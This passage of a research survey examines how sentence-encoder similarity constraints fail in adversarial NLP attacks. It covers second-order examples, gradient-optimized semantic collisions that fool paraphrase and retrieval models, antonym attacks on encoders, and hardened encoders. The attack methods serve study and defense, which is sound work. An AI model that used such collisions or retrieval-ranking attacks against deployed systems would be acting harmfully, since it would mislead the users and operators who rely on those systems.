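This test requires the encoder to identify which number satisfies a condition, while a similarity constraint only requires it to detect that a number has changed. *RAGShield* (2026) tested whether encoders detect such changes, using 174 altered figures in passages written like government documents. The average cosine with the original was at least 0.997 under both encoders tested. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a cosine of 0.99983, and passages with small changes in an amount were no closer to the original than passages with large ones.

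*RAGShield* attributes this to the same dilution that hides a single swapped word in a long text. If an embedding averages n token vectors, and a change to t of them moves each by at most B, the embedding moves by at most (t/n) · B. This bound ignores how the new number affects the other token vectors, but the measured cosines fit it. In the production system that Frias audited, changes to quantities were also much harder to detect than negations, as were changes from "must" to "should".

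Sentence encoders give names too much weight, so a change of names can move a text further in the embedding than a change of meaning. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a story with two variants. One told the same story with different names, and the other told an opposite story but kept the original name, Alejandro. Most encoders put the opposite story closer to the original.

Whether changing a name should count as changing the meaning depends on the task. Changing the names in a review does not affect whether the review is favourable, so a constraint that rejects the change would exclude a valid attack on a sentiment classifier. For a system that answers questions about who did what, changing a name can change the right answer, so no single distance between the original and the changed text would suit both tasks.

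### Should a negated sentence stay close?

One reply to much of this evidence is that an encoder ought to put a sentence near its negation, because both are about the same thing. Zhu and colleagues accept this and expect the cosine between the two to be "fairly high". Someone searching for whether a drug works also wants to find the study that found it doesn't. An encoder that put "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" as far apart as two random sentences would be bad at searching and grouping documents.

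The reply is correct about encoders as general tools, and a cosine of 0.9 between a sentence and its negation is not a fault in itself. But the triplet tests require only that a paraphrase be closer to the sentence than the negation is. An encoder could keep sentences on the same topic close together and still pass by giving negations a cosine of around 0.85 and paraphrases 0.95 or more. Shared topic doesn't explain why an encoder places a negation closer than a paraphrase, because the paraphrase has the same topic.

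The reply is even weaker as a defence of similarity constraints. An attack that swaps a few words rarely changes the subject, so nearly every candidate scores well for staying on topic, whether or not its meaning has survived. The constraint needs to detect whether the text still makes the same claim, which has little effect on the embeddings of a topic-oriented encoder.

People also seem to give less weight to shared words than encoders do. In the experiment by Denning and colleagues, people compared two sentences with "The lawyer saved the author". Both reverse the roles, but "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the original words, while "The attorney was rescued by the writer" changes the grammar and all the main words. People rated the first as no more similar to the original than the second, but all four language models put the first much closer.

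In contrast, *MOLDCAST* (2026) argues that cosine cannot express contradiction even in principle, because similarity is transitive. If two passages are both very close to a third, they must be fairly close to each other, but two passages that contradict the same claim may agree with each other. This is a good argument against using high cosines to search for contradictions, the task *MOLDCAST* addresses. But a similarity constraint requires contradictions to have lower cosines than paraphrases, which the geometry allows. Contrastive training on inference data already pushes encoders in this direction, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains them further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. The main obstacle is that most training data and benchmarks reward encoders for recognizing the topic.

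## When the similarity model makes the mistake

A sentence encoder is also a trained model, so altered text can fool it just as it can fool the target model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, an inference dataset. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down". The target model correctly predicts entailment with 99.8% probability. When the hypothesis is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model predicts contradiction with 99.9% probability.

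The target model's new answer is right. But the USE cosine between the two hypotheses is 0.93, well above TextFooler's minimum of 0.878, so an evaluation with that minimum would count the answer as a mistake.

Morris, who also led the study behind TFAdjusted, calls a text a second-order adversarial example if the constraint accepts it even though its meaning has changed. A first-order adversarial example fools the target model, and the constraint is right to accept it. A text can be second-order whether or not it fools the target model. The attack reports a success if the target model changes its answer; otherwise it moves on, and nobody notices the encoder's error.

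### How a search selects the encoder's errors

An encoder can judge most altered texts correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones an attack reports. Suppose an attack tries 50 replacements for each of five words, producing 250 altered texts, and 10 of them keep the meaning. That 4% is close to what Chiang and Lee found for the kind of candidate list TextFooler uses, where about 6% of the words were synonyms in the right sense or other forms of the original word.

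Suppose also that the constraint accepts 90% of the texts that keep the meaning and 5% of those that change it, so it is right about 95% of the time. The target model wrongly changes its answer on only 2% of the texts that keep the meaning. Half of the texts that change the meaning also change the right answer, and the target model gives the new right answer each time.

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
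|---|---|---|
| Altered texts | 10 | 240 |
| Constraint accepts | 9 | 12 |
| Constraint accepts and target model changes its answer | 0.18 | 6 |

About 97% of the apparent successes are then the encoder's errors. If the candidates are independent, the attack appears to succeed on nearly every input, but only 17% of inputs have a real mistake to find.

The constraint removes most of the texts that change the meaning, but these outnumber the faithful texts 24 to 1 before filtering. The attack then keeps only the texts on which the target model changes its answer, and a good model does that mainly when the meaning has changed. A better target model therefore raises the share of successes that are due to the encoder's mistakes. If the target model erred on only 0.5% of the faithful texts, that share would rise to 99%. Improving the encoder helps, but cutting its false acceptances from 5% to 1%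 still leaves the share at 87%.

These rates are invented, and real candidates are not independent, because if one antonym of a word passes the similarity check, the others probably will too. TextFooler also picks the text with the highest similarity score among those that change the label, which favours faithful texts but also those whose similarity the encoder overestimates. Still, the example shows why an encoder's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the texts that survive a search.

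### An attack on the encoder itself

To measure how easily a constraint accepts bad texts, Morris ran two attacks at each of many similarity thresholds. The first is an ordinary attack on a classifier, which swaps words for synonyms from the dictionary WordNet until the label changes, using only texts above the threshold. The second targets the encoder instead. It swaps words for WordNet antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above the threshold. Both attacks exclude replacements that the language model GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original word.

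Plotting the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack, as the threshold varies, gives the constraint robustness curve. Under a good constraint, the synonym attack already succeeds often at thresholds where the antonym attack still fails, so the curve rises steeply. The summary score is the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic:

ACCS = area under the curve / (highest synonym success rate × highest antonym success rate)

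The ACCS divides the area by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates because neither attack succeeds on every text, even without a constraint. In a toy example with an area of 0.105 and highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the ACCS is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5.

Morris compared USE, which represents each text as a single vector, with BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token. The table gives the ACCS of USE and then of BERTScore for three target models on three datasets, with 100 examples from each dataset.

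| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.730 / 0.590 | 0.678 / 0.569 | 0.721 / 0.575 |
| SST-2 | 0.423 / 0.290 | 0.464 / 0.407 | 0.511 / 0.405 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.383 / 0.382 | 0.427 / 0.388 | 0.466 / 0.448 |

USE scores higher in all nine settings, though in one by only 0.001. These are not nine independent tests. The antonym attack involves no target model, so the three settings on each dataset differ only in the synonym attack. Morris also notes that neither constraint scored especially high.

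The ranking partly reverses on fixed pairs of sentences. The next table gives the probability that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings, so random guessing would give 0.5. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words, and Morris made the last dataset by replacing 10% to 50% of the words in SNLI hypotheses with either synonyms or antonyms.

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
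|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Altered SNLI hypotheses | 0.635 | 0.710 |

PAWS and the altered hypotheses resemble attack output more than the Quora questions do, so one would have expected BERTScore to be the better constraint. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE is better at judging larger ones. This fits the antonym attack, which has to change three words. Splitting the altered hypotheses by the number of changed words would test this directly.

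Another possible explanation is that BERTScore is better on average but makes worse errors in extreme cases. A score on fixed pairs counts every pair equally, while a search can succeed with only the few pairs that a constraint misjudges most. The tests may also have covered only the strict end of BERTScore's range. Morris estimates that a USE threshold of 0.8 may correspond to about 0.5 under BERTScore, but the thresholds on two of the three datasets ran only from 0.75 to 1.

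### Which kind is more common

The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at every threshold. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be first-order, meaning real mistakes by the target model.

The experiment cannot establish that, because nobody checked the texts that the synonym attack produced. It counts them all as first-order, although WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. The antonym attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the encoder, because many sentences do not have three words with antonyms that pass the GPT-2 check.

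Antonyms can also cancel out. In one published second-order example, a film that "may please those who love" a certain kind of movie becomes one that "may displease those who hate" it, which is nearly compatible with the original. The target model correctly kept its negative label.

Morris also cites human ratings in which two well-known attacks preserved the meaning around 65% of the time. That figure may be TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5 expressed as a percentage, rather than the share of texts that kept their meaning.

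Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) checked this directly in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They ran TextFooler with three different similarity constraints and showed 100 successful attacks from each run to five people, who rated from 1 to 4 whether the original and altered texts had a similar meaning. A text passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. The table gives the attack success rate in percent before and after removing the texts that failed. SPE is their own encoder.

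| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4 → 41.5 | 92.7 → 38.9 | 89.0 → 61.4 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 → 20.4 | 64.2 → 18.6 | 68.3 → 30.7 |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1 → 27.0 | 65.8 → 37.5 | 65.6 → 45.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 → 7.2 | 89.8 → 7.2 | 87.4 → 36.7 |

With USE, 57% to 92% of the successes failed, so second-order examples outnumbered first-order ones on every dataset. The result was worst on Yelp, which has by far the longest texts. BERTScore did about as well as USE on three datasets and better on the hateful tweets. This matches neither of the two rankings above.

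Even when the similarity model wrongly accepts a text whose meaning has changed, the target model can still be wrong about that text. Ratings collected by Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a review often keeps its sentiment even when it loses much of its meaning. If the target model then misclassifies the sentiment, both models have made a mistake.

SPE averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on human labels for tasks such as inference, emotion and sentiment. Changing "This movie is so good" to "This movie is so bad" gives a cosine of 0.90 under USE and 0.63 under SPE, while changing "good" to "tasty" gives 0.89 under USE and 0.95 under SPE. Two of the seven classifiers were trained on film and Yelp reviews, so SPE partly acts as a second sentiment classifier on those datasets, although it also did better on the tweets.

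SPE lowered the reported success rate on film reviews and raised the real one. The real rate could rise because the constraint applies during the search, and an attack stops at its first apparent success. When the constraint blocks a bad text, the attack keeps looking and sometimes finds a good one. Filtering a fixed set of finished texts could not have this effect. The earlier encoder's errors had inflated the reported success rate and also made the attack stop before it found some of the target model's real mistakes.

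### Unrelated texts that score as similar

The antonym attack keeps most of the original sentence. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) dropped that restriction in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. They looked for texts unrelated to the original that a model scores as similar to it, which they call semantic collisions.

Song and colleagues' method needs full access to the model. It starts with a fixed number of positions, each holding a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Because probabilities can change smoothly, the method can use the model's gradients to adjust them and raise the similarity score. A search then picks actual words one position at a time, and the two steps repeat until the score stops rising. To keep the result unrelated to the original, they first remove the original's content words from the vocabulary, along with at least 500 of the words most similar to the original.

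One target was the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" The method produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince", which a paraphrase model accepted as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. "Seller" and "marijuana" evidently got past the word filter, so this collision is somewhat related to the question, but no reader would call it a paraphrase.

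The method fooled paraphrase models, which read both texts together, in about 97% of attempts on two datasets. A system that suggests replies in a conversation is closer to a similarity constraint, because it gives each text its own vector and compares the vectors by dot product. In that system, the collision ranked first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time.

Collisions show how wrong a similarity score can be when someone optimizes for it. An ordinary attack such as TextFooler will rarely produce anything this extreme, because it does not use the encoder's gradients and changes only a few words.

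Collisions are also specific to the model. Those made for one BERT paraphrase model worked on a second one, trained from a different random start, up to 64.5% of the time, but never on a model based on RoBERTa. BERTScore gave the collisions negative scores, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for real paraphrases.

Scoring the finished texts with a model that the search never used can therefore catch some of the errors that the search selected. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) uses BERTScore inside its attack and reports USE scores afterwards. Against BERT, its texts had average USE scores of 0.65 to 0.72 on three datasets, higher than those of every rival attack. But a second encoder gives no protection against errors that most encoders share. All nine encoders in Cao's test gave the negated polar bear sentence a score of at least 0.93.

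A filter for improbable wording helps less. It easily removes the nonsensical collisions, but Song and colleagues also used a language model to make fluent ones. On one paraphrase dataset, a filter strict enough to block 90% of the fluent collisions would also have rejected 95% of the genuine sentences.

### Hardened encoders

Other researchers have tried to train encoders that are harder to fool. *RobustEmbed* (Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi, 2023) builds on the version of SimCSE that needs no labels, which trains the encoder to pull two encodings of the same sentence together. It adds a third encoding, made by shifting the sentence's word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the encoder to pull it towards the others.

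Across seven datasets, TextFooler succeeded against 38% of texts when the classifier was built on RobustEmbed, compared with 73% for SimCSE. In another test, attacks altered rated sentence pairs to push the model's similarity score away from the human rating. TextFooler's success rate there fell from 22.6% to 8.2%. The test assumes that the human rating still applies after the edits, but second-order examples undermine that assumption.

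RobustEmbed is trained only to ignore small changes, and nothing in its training teaches it that adding "not" changes a sentence's meaning. That may suit a classifier, but a similarity constraint usually errs by accepting a change that it should reject. Rafiei Asl and colleagues leave training on hard negatives, such as contradictions, to future work.

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach further. They train a small network on top of BERT to give a sentence nearly the same vector after most of its content words have been deleted, masked or swapped for synonyms. The average cosine with the original is still 0.86 with half of the content words deleted, and 0.73 with 90% deleted. They say that they measure stability, not whether the meaning survives. A constraint that used this encoder with a threshold of 0.7 would typically accept a sentence that had lost 90%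 of its content words.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured the harm from training for stability alone. They used two attacks on inference models: a synonym attack, which succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack, which replaces one word and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. The table gives success rates in percent for BERT on MultiNLI.

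| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| On random synonym swaps | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training on synonyms made the model more likely to miss an antonym. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. The balanced method uses the cosine between sentence representations to pull the synonym version of a sentence towards the original and push the antonym version away. It protects against synonym attacks less well than synonym training does, but it does better than normal training on both attacks.

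An antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so the last column overstates the errors somewhat. The models are also classifiers, so applying the result to similarity constraints is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the balanced method changes the same distances that a constraint relies on.

A long search is the hardest test of a hardened encoder. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked search engines that compare a query with passages by cosine similarity. The attack starts from an irrelevant passage and tries 256 edited versions per step. It stops when the passage outranks all 8.8 million others, or after 512 steps.

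Against an encoder without special training, swaps guided by the encoder's gradients always succeeded, after 16 steps on average. Swaps proposed by a separate language model also always succeeded, after 34 steps. Both attacks still succeeded every time against the best-defended encoder, which had trained on several kinds of attack at once, but the gradient-guided swaps needed 24 steps and the language model's swaps needed 44.

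Hardening therefore increased the search needed to find the encoder's errors but did not remove them. It did not make the encoder worse at its normal tasks. Tamber and colleagues also warn that a smaller search budget makes robustness look stronger than it is. The same applies to a similarity constraint, which may look reliable against an attack that tries 50 texts and fail against one that tries 5,000.

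### Token matching and entailment as judges

Since any single encoder can be fooled, one might replace the cosine of sentence embeddings with a different judge. BERTScore is the smallest step away from it. In the version that Moraffah and Liu use,

score = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

where uᵢ is the vector of the ith token in the original and vⱼ that of the jth token in the altered text. Each original token finds its best match, and the score is a weighted average in which rare words count more.

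This average dilutes a change much as a sentence embedding does. Suppose that all n tokens have equal weight, that context does not affect their vectors, and that one word is replaced by another whose vector has cosine r with the original. If the new word is the old one's best match, the score is (n − 1 + r)/n, the same as for a sentence embedding that averages perpendicular word vectors. With the same fixed vectors, inserting "not" or exchanging two names leaves the score at exactly 1, because every original token can still match itself. In practice context does change the vectors, so real scores are lower, but a negation lowers the score only through those changes. BERTScore is also a little slower than USE. In tests by Herel and colleagues, TextFooler took 0.99 seconds per film review with BERTScore and 0.82 with USE.

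Entailment is a bigger departure. If a entails b and b entails a, the two sentences make the same claim. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) turns this into a score, using an inference model's probabilities:

P(a ≡ b) = √( P(a ⇒ b) · P(b ⇒ a) )

Entailment must be checked in both directions. "Two men are sitting" entails "Two people are sitting" with a probability of perhaps 0.95, but the reverse might get only 0.10, which makes the score 0.31. An inference model processes both sentences together and is trained on contradictions, so it should easily reject "Two women are standing down".

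But inference models are also common targets of attacks such as TextFooler. Like the encoders, they can be misled by matching words. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an inference model often gave high entailment scores to statements that people had marked as wrong, sometimes because of shallow word overlap. It recommends using the model as a diagnostic aid, not as a replacement for human judgment.

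Dedicated inference models can also fail badly outside their training material. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tested models on comparing pairs of commands that AI agents send to software tools. GPT-4.1 agreed with four other large language models on 95% to 98% of pairs, but with DeBERTa, one such inference model, on only 41.6%. This does not show that GPT-4.1 was right, since large language models may share errors.

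### Language models and people as judges

Several studies from 2026 compare automatic judges with people. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each answer "same meaning" 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs by chance. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

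The study closest to attack research is *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). On 150 attacked texts, its language-model judge agreed with each of two human annotators (kappa 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.63).

In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings of paraphrases exactly matched the rounded average of three people's ratings 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. However, nearly all of the paraphrases were good, and GPT-4o found only five failures among 2,400, so the study provides little evidence about how well it catches bad ones. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) has a similar limitation. People agreed with its automatic equivalence check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs, but these were all rewordings that the check had already accepted.

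The figures were lower for a harder task in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), where a judge had to rate how closely five answers agreed in meaning. The judge matched the human score exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that text embedding models agreed with people's comparative judgments of similarity 57% to 69% of the time. The language-model judges look clearly better, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

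How much a better judge helps depends on when it is used. Suppose a judge is used only on finished attacks, and accepts 95% of texts that keep the meaning and 10% of those that don't. In the study by Herel and colleagues, 43% of the film reviews that got past USE had kept their meaning. Among those that the judge also accepted, the share would be 88%. For Yelp reviews, the share would rise from 8% to 45%.

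If the search used the same judge, the selection problem would return, because the attack could try hundreds of texts until the judge wrongly accepted one. Language models can make such mistakes. Tamber and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which inserting arbitrary text into a passage fooled language models that were judging its relevance.

People are too slow to be queried during a search, so the search can't exploit their mistakes. Their judgments are still noisy, as the kappa of 0.63 shows. It helps to ask them for the correct label instead of a similarity rating. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts in a shuffled order, the labels matched for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI examples. A person asked to label "Two women are standing down" would presumably answer "contradiction", which would show, without any measure of similarity, that the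 target model was right.

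## Why one embedding space does not suit every task

Henderson and colleagues recognized that their measure of gain depends on the encoder. They remark that "well-generalized embedding spaces are difficult to create" and suggest learning a space for the problem at hand, in which distances between inputs correlate with distances between outputs. Their only support for the remark is a citation of *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* by Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018). That study found that InferSent fails on a simple kind of sentence, but also that the failure was easy to repair, so it supports the remark less strongly than a reader might assume from the citation.

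### Shortcuts in the training data

Dasgupta and colleagues generated about 44,000 sentence pairs from templates, using mostly words that are common in SNLI, the inference dataset InferSent was trained on. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z". The table shows the hypotheses for the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", with the percent accuracy of InferSent and of a classifier that uses averaged GloVe vectors.

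| Hypothesis that follows | Hypothesis that contradicts | Word average | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49.0 | 45.2 |

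Both hypotheses in a row contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order gives them the same label and cannot score above 50%. InferSent scored no higher than 50% either, although it labelled 84.84% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. It labelled most pairs with identical words as entailments and most pairs that differed by "less" or "not" as contradictions, regardless of who was more cheerful.

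Low word overlap and negation both work well as signs of contradiction in SNLI. The people who wrote its contradictions usually described a different scene, such as people watching a ball game instead of climbing a ladder in a tree. Contradictions make up a third of the dataset, but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most word overlap. Pairs containing a negation are contradictions 58.4% of the time overall and 60.0% of the time among the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, where only 24.8% of all pairs are contradictions.

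The evidence for a similar shortcut with antonyms such as "more" and "less" is weaker. Across SNLI, 61.2% of pairs with an antonym are contradictions, but the share is only 28.9% among high-overlap pairs, which most resemble the comparisons. InferSent would have had to learn this shortcut from pairs with little overlap and apply it to the comparisons.

Dasgupta and colleagues then tried two fixes using 40,000 of the comparison pairs, about 7% of the size of SNLI. They continued training the finished model on comparisons alone, and separately trained a new model on both datasets together.

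| Training data | Accuracy on comparisons | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 45.36% | 84.84% |
| SNLI first, then comparisons | 99.8% | 56.37% |
| Both together, from the start | 99.55% or 100% | 84.96% |

(The lower of the two figures appears in the paper's text and the higher in its table.) After continued training, InferSent scored only slightly better on SNLI, its original task, than the word-average classifier, which scores 53.99%. It had lost almost all the accuracy its LSTMs had added. Training on both datasets from the start caused no loss of accuracy.

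Only the data differed between the first row and the last, so the data caused the failure. The architecture can represent who is more cheerful than whom. InferSent places "Imogen loves Lilly" very close to "Lilly loves Imogen", and one explanation is that its last step ignores word order. This result qualifies that explanation, because the LSTMs can apparently put information about roles into the values before that step if the training data makes it useful.

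The repair may be narrower than the table suggests. The test comparisons came from the same templates as the training comparisons, so the new model may have learned a rule about "more" and "than" that does not help it tell who loves whom. Dasgupta and colleagues leave this open. They also measured a classifier's labels rather than cosines, so the retrained encoder might still place the two comparisons close together.

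On this evidence, a general space is hard to create because nobody knows in advance which kinds of sentence the training data covers poorly, and fixing one weakness can cause another. *RAGAL* (2026) describes how developers at a government agency fine-tuned a search encoder on support tickets. The share of relevant tickets among the first ten results rose from 0.663 to 0.850. The same figure for documents fell from 0.881 to 0.849, which the developers noticed only after they built a separate test for documents. Adding generated questions about the documents to the training data reversed the drop and kept the gain on tickets.

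*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar loss in product search. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered an encoder's average score on six other search datasets from 44.6 to 41.6, while a training method that accounts for the vectors' limited capacity kept it at 44.3. Both losses are much smaller than InferSent's 28 points, and better training removed most or all of each.

### Three sentences and two tasks

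Better training cannot help when two tasks require opposite answers. Take three sentences from reviews:

- A: "The pasta was delicious."
- B: "The pasta was awful."
- C: "The hotel bed was wonderful."

If review A shares only its topic with review B and only its sentiment with review C, then A should be closer to B when sorting by topic and closer to C when sorting by sentiment. An encoder that gives each sentence one vector also gives each pair of sentences one cosine, so no amount of data or computing power can produce an encoder whose cosine gets both orderings right.

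A simple model shows what the encoder has to choose. Suppose that one part of each embedding represents the topic and the rest represents the sentiment, and that the topic part accounts for a share w of the vector's squared length. The cosine of two sentences is then

cos = w · t + (1 − w) · s

where t is the cosine between the topic parts and s the cosine between the sentiment parts. Let t be 1 for the same topic and 0 for different topics, and let s be 1 for the same sentiment and −1 for opposite sentiments. Then cos(A, B) = 2w − 1 and cos(A, C) = 1 − w, so B is the nearer neighbour if w is above 2/3 and C is if w is below 2/3.

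The embedding contains everything both tasks need, so only the cosine's fixed weighting is unsuitable. One embedding can therefore serve many tasks if vectors are compared differently for each task.

A similarity constraint is supposed to check the whole meaning of a text, but any threshold below 1 allows some change, and the weights determine which kind. If an altered text matches the original in every respect, t and s are both 1 and the cosine is 1 for any w, but few attacks produce perfect paraphrases.

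With w = 0.95, for example, "The pasta was awful" has a cosine of 0.90 with the original, which is above TextFooler's minimum of 0.878. If the topic parts of "pasta" and "soup" have a cosine of 0.85, "The soup was delicious" gets 0.86 and fails. In a test of a sentiment classifier, this constraint would accept the reversal and reject the harmless change. The 0.90 is plausible, since USE gave the same score when "good" became "bad" in a sentence about a film.

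### Naming the aspect

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, make the same argument about human ratings. They write the overall similarity of two sentences as a weighted sum over aspects,

similarity = Σᵢ wᵢ simᵢ(s₁, s₂), with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

and point out that every rater chooses the weights without stating them. Their test, conditional semantic textual similarity (C-STS), states the aspect. One caption describes a windsurfer skimming the water and another a surfer riding a wave. Their similarity is 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", because both stand on a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". The dataset has 18,908 such ratings, and each pair of captions comes with one condition that makes the two similar and one that makes them different.

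SimCSE's larger version had a Spearman correlation of 88.1 (out of 100) with human ratings on the ordinary STS benchmark. On C-STS it scored 1.9, although its input included the condition. The score is so low because C-STS rates each pair under two conditions, and an encoder that gives the pair nearly the same cosine under both will be wrong about one of them, however well it judges overall similarity. After training on C-STS, the same encoder reached 47.5, while GPT-4, given instructions and a few examples, reached 43.6.

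Faulty ratings account for part of these low scores. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, re-rated the validation set and found discrepancies on 55% of it. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, checked 300 of the original ratings and judged 23% inaccurate. They had two language models revise the training data, which raised a small model's score from 69.7 to 73.9 on the same test.

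Raters disagree partly because a condition specifies which part of the meaning to compare, but not how much that part may differ. If the condition is "number of people", one rater may call two and three similar because the numbers are close, while another calls them different because they are not equal.

Encoders that accept an instruction with each text are poor at this task without further training. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested several of them. Encoding the condition with the sentence in the instruction, then subtracting the embedding of the condition alone, works better than encoding the sentence with the condition as the instruction. The subtraction leaves mainly what the sentence adds to the condition, such as "orange" for "colour of the dress". The last column of the table gives the results with a small network trained to transform these embeddings before the cosine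 is taken.

| Encoder | Sentence encoded | Condition encoded, then subtracted | With a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 74.9 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 11.9 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 7.2 | 20.4 | 64.2 |
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 3.8 | 15.4 | 65.1 |

The newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 24.6 without training, 71.6 with the small network and 79.9 with a fine-tuned encoder. A fine-tuned SimCSE with less than a twentieth as many parameters reached 79.5, so training on the task mattered far more than model size. The small network takes less than a minute to train and does not change the encoder, which confirms that the embeddings already contained most of the information and that plain cosine did not capture it.

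In one example, one sentence describes a woman in an orange dress playing tennis, and the other describes a girl in a grey uniform playing tennis. The ordinary cosine between the two sentences is 0.50. People rated their similarity 1 for "color of the dress" and 5 for "name of the game", but the NV-Embed-v2 cosines for these conditions differ only slightly, at 0.48 and 0.62. After training, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.97.

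*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) avoids fine-tuning. It prompts an ordinary language model to express a text in one word with respect to a given condition, then uses the model's internal vector as the embedding.

Conditional encoders are consistent with the argument about the three sentences, because they give a pair a different cosine for each task. A researcher attacking a sentiment classifier could apply the argument by using "opinion of the film" as the condition and ignoring changes to everything else. The published scores are only a rough guide to how well this would work, since C-STS consists of image captions and its training and test sets share some sentences and conditions.

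### How many neighbourhoods fit into a vector

A vector with a limited number of dimensions might also be unable to represent all the groupings that different tasks require. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves such a limit for search, where a system returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector.

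Suppose there are n documents, and users may want any set of k of them. For each set, there has to be a query vector whose cosine with every document in the set is higher than its cosine with every other document, by at least 2γ. The number γ is called the margin. If two queries call for different sets, each has to prefer a document that the other ranks lower, and it follows that their vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, so in d dimensions there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them. Writing C(n, k) for the number of possible sets,

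C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With 100 documents and k = 2, there are 4,950 pairs. For a margin of 0.1, the bound is 8.51/2.40, or 3.5, so the embedding needs at least four dimensions. With a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100 and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. Most current encoders have between several hundred and about 5,000 dimensions, so the bound rules out only tasks that require every possible large set.

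Real systems should need more than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, they needed about 18 dimensions for all pairs of 100 documents. They then built a dataset, LIMIT, to test actual encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

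The task is trivial for a reader, but leading encoders struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their first 100 results. When the search was limited to the 46 relevant documents, the best encoder found fewer than 60% of the right ones in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and the queries together, answered every query correctly. BM25, a traditional word-matching method, was nearly perfect on the full dataset, but its score fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46-document version with synonyms.

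The number of dimensions does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version of LIMIT, yet encoders with up to 4,096 dimensions could not solve it. Their paper's title therefore overstates what LIMIT demonstrates, and replies from 2026 have made this clearer.

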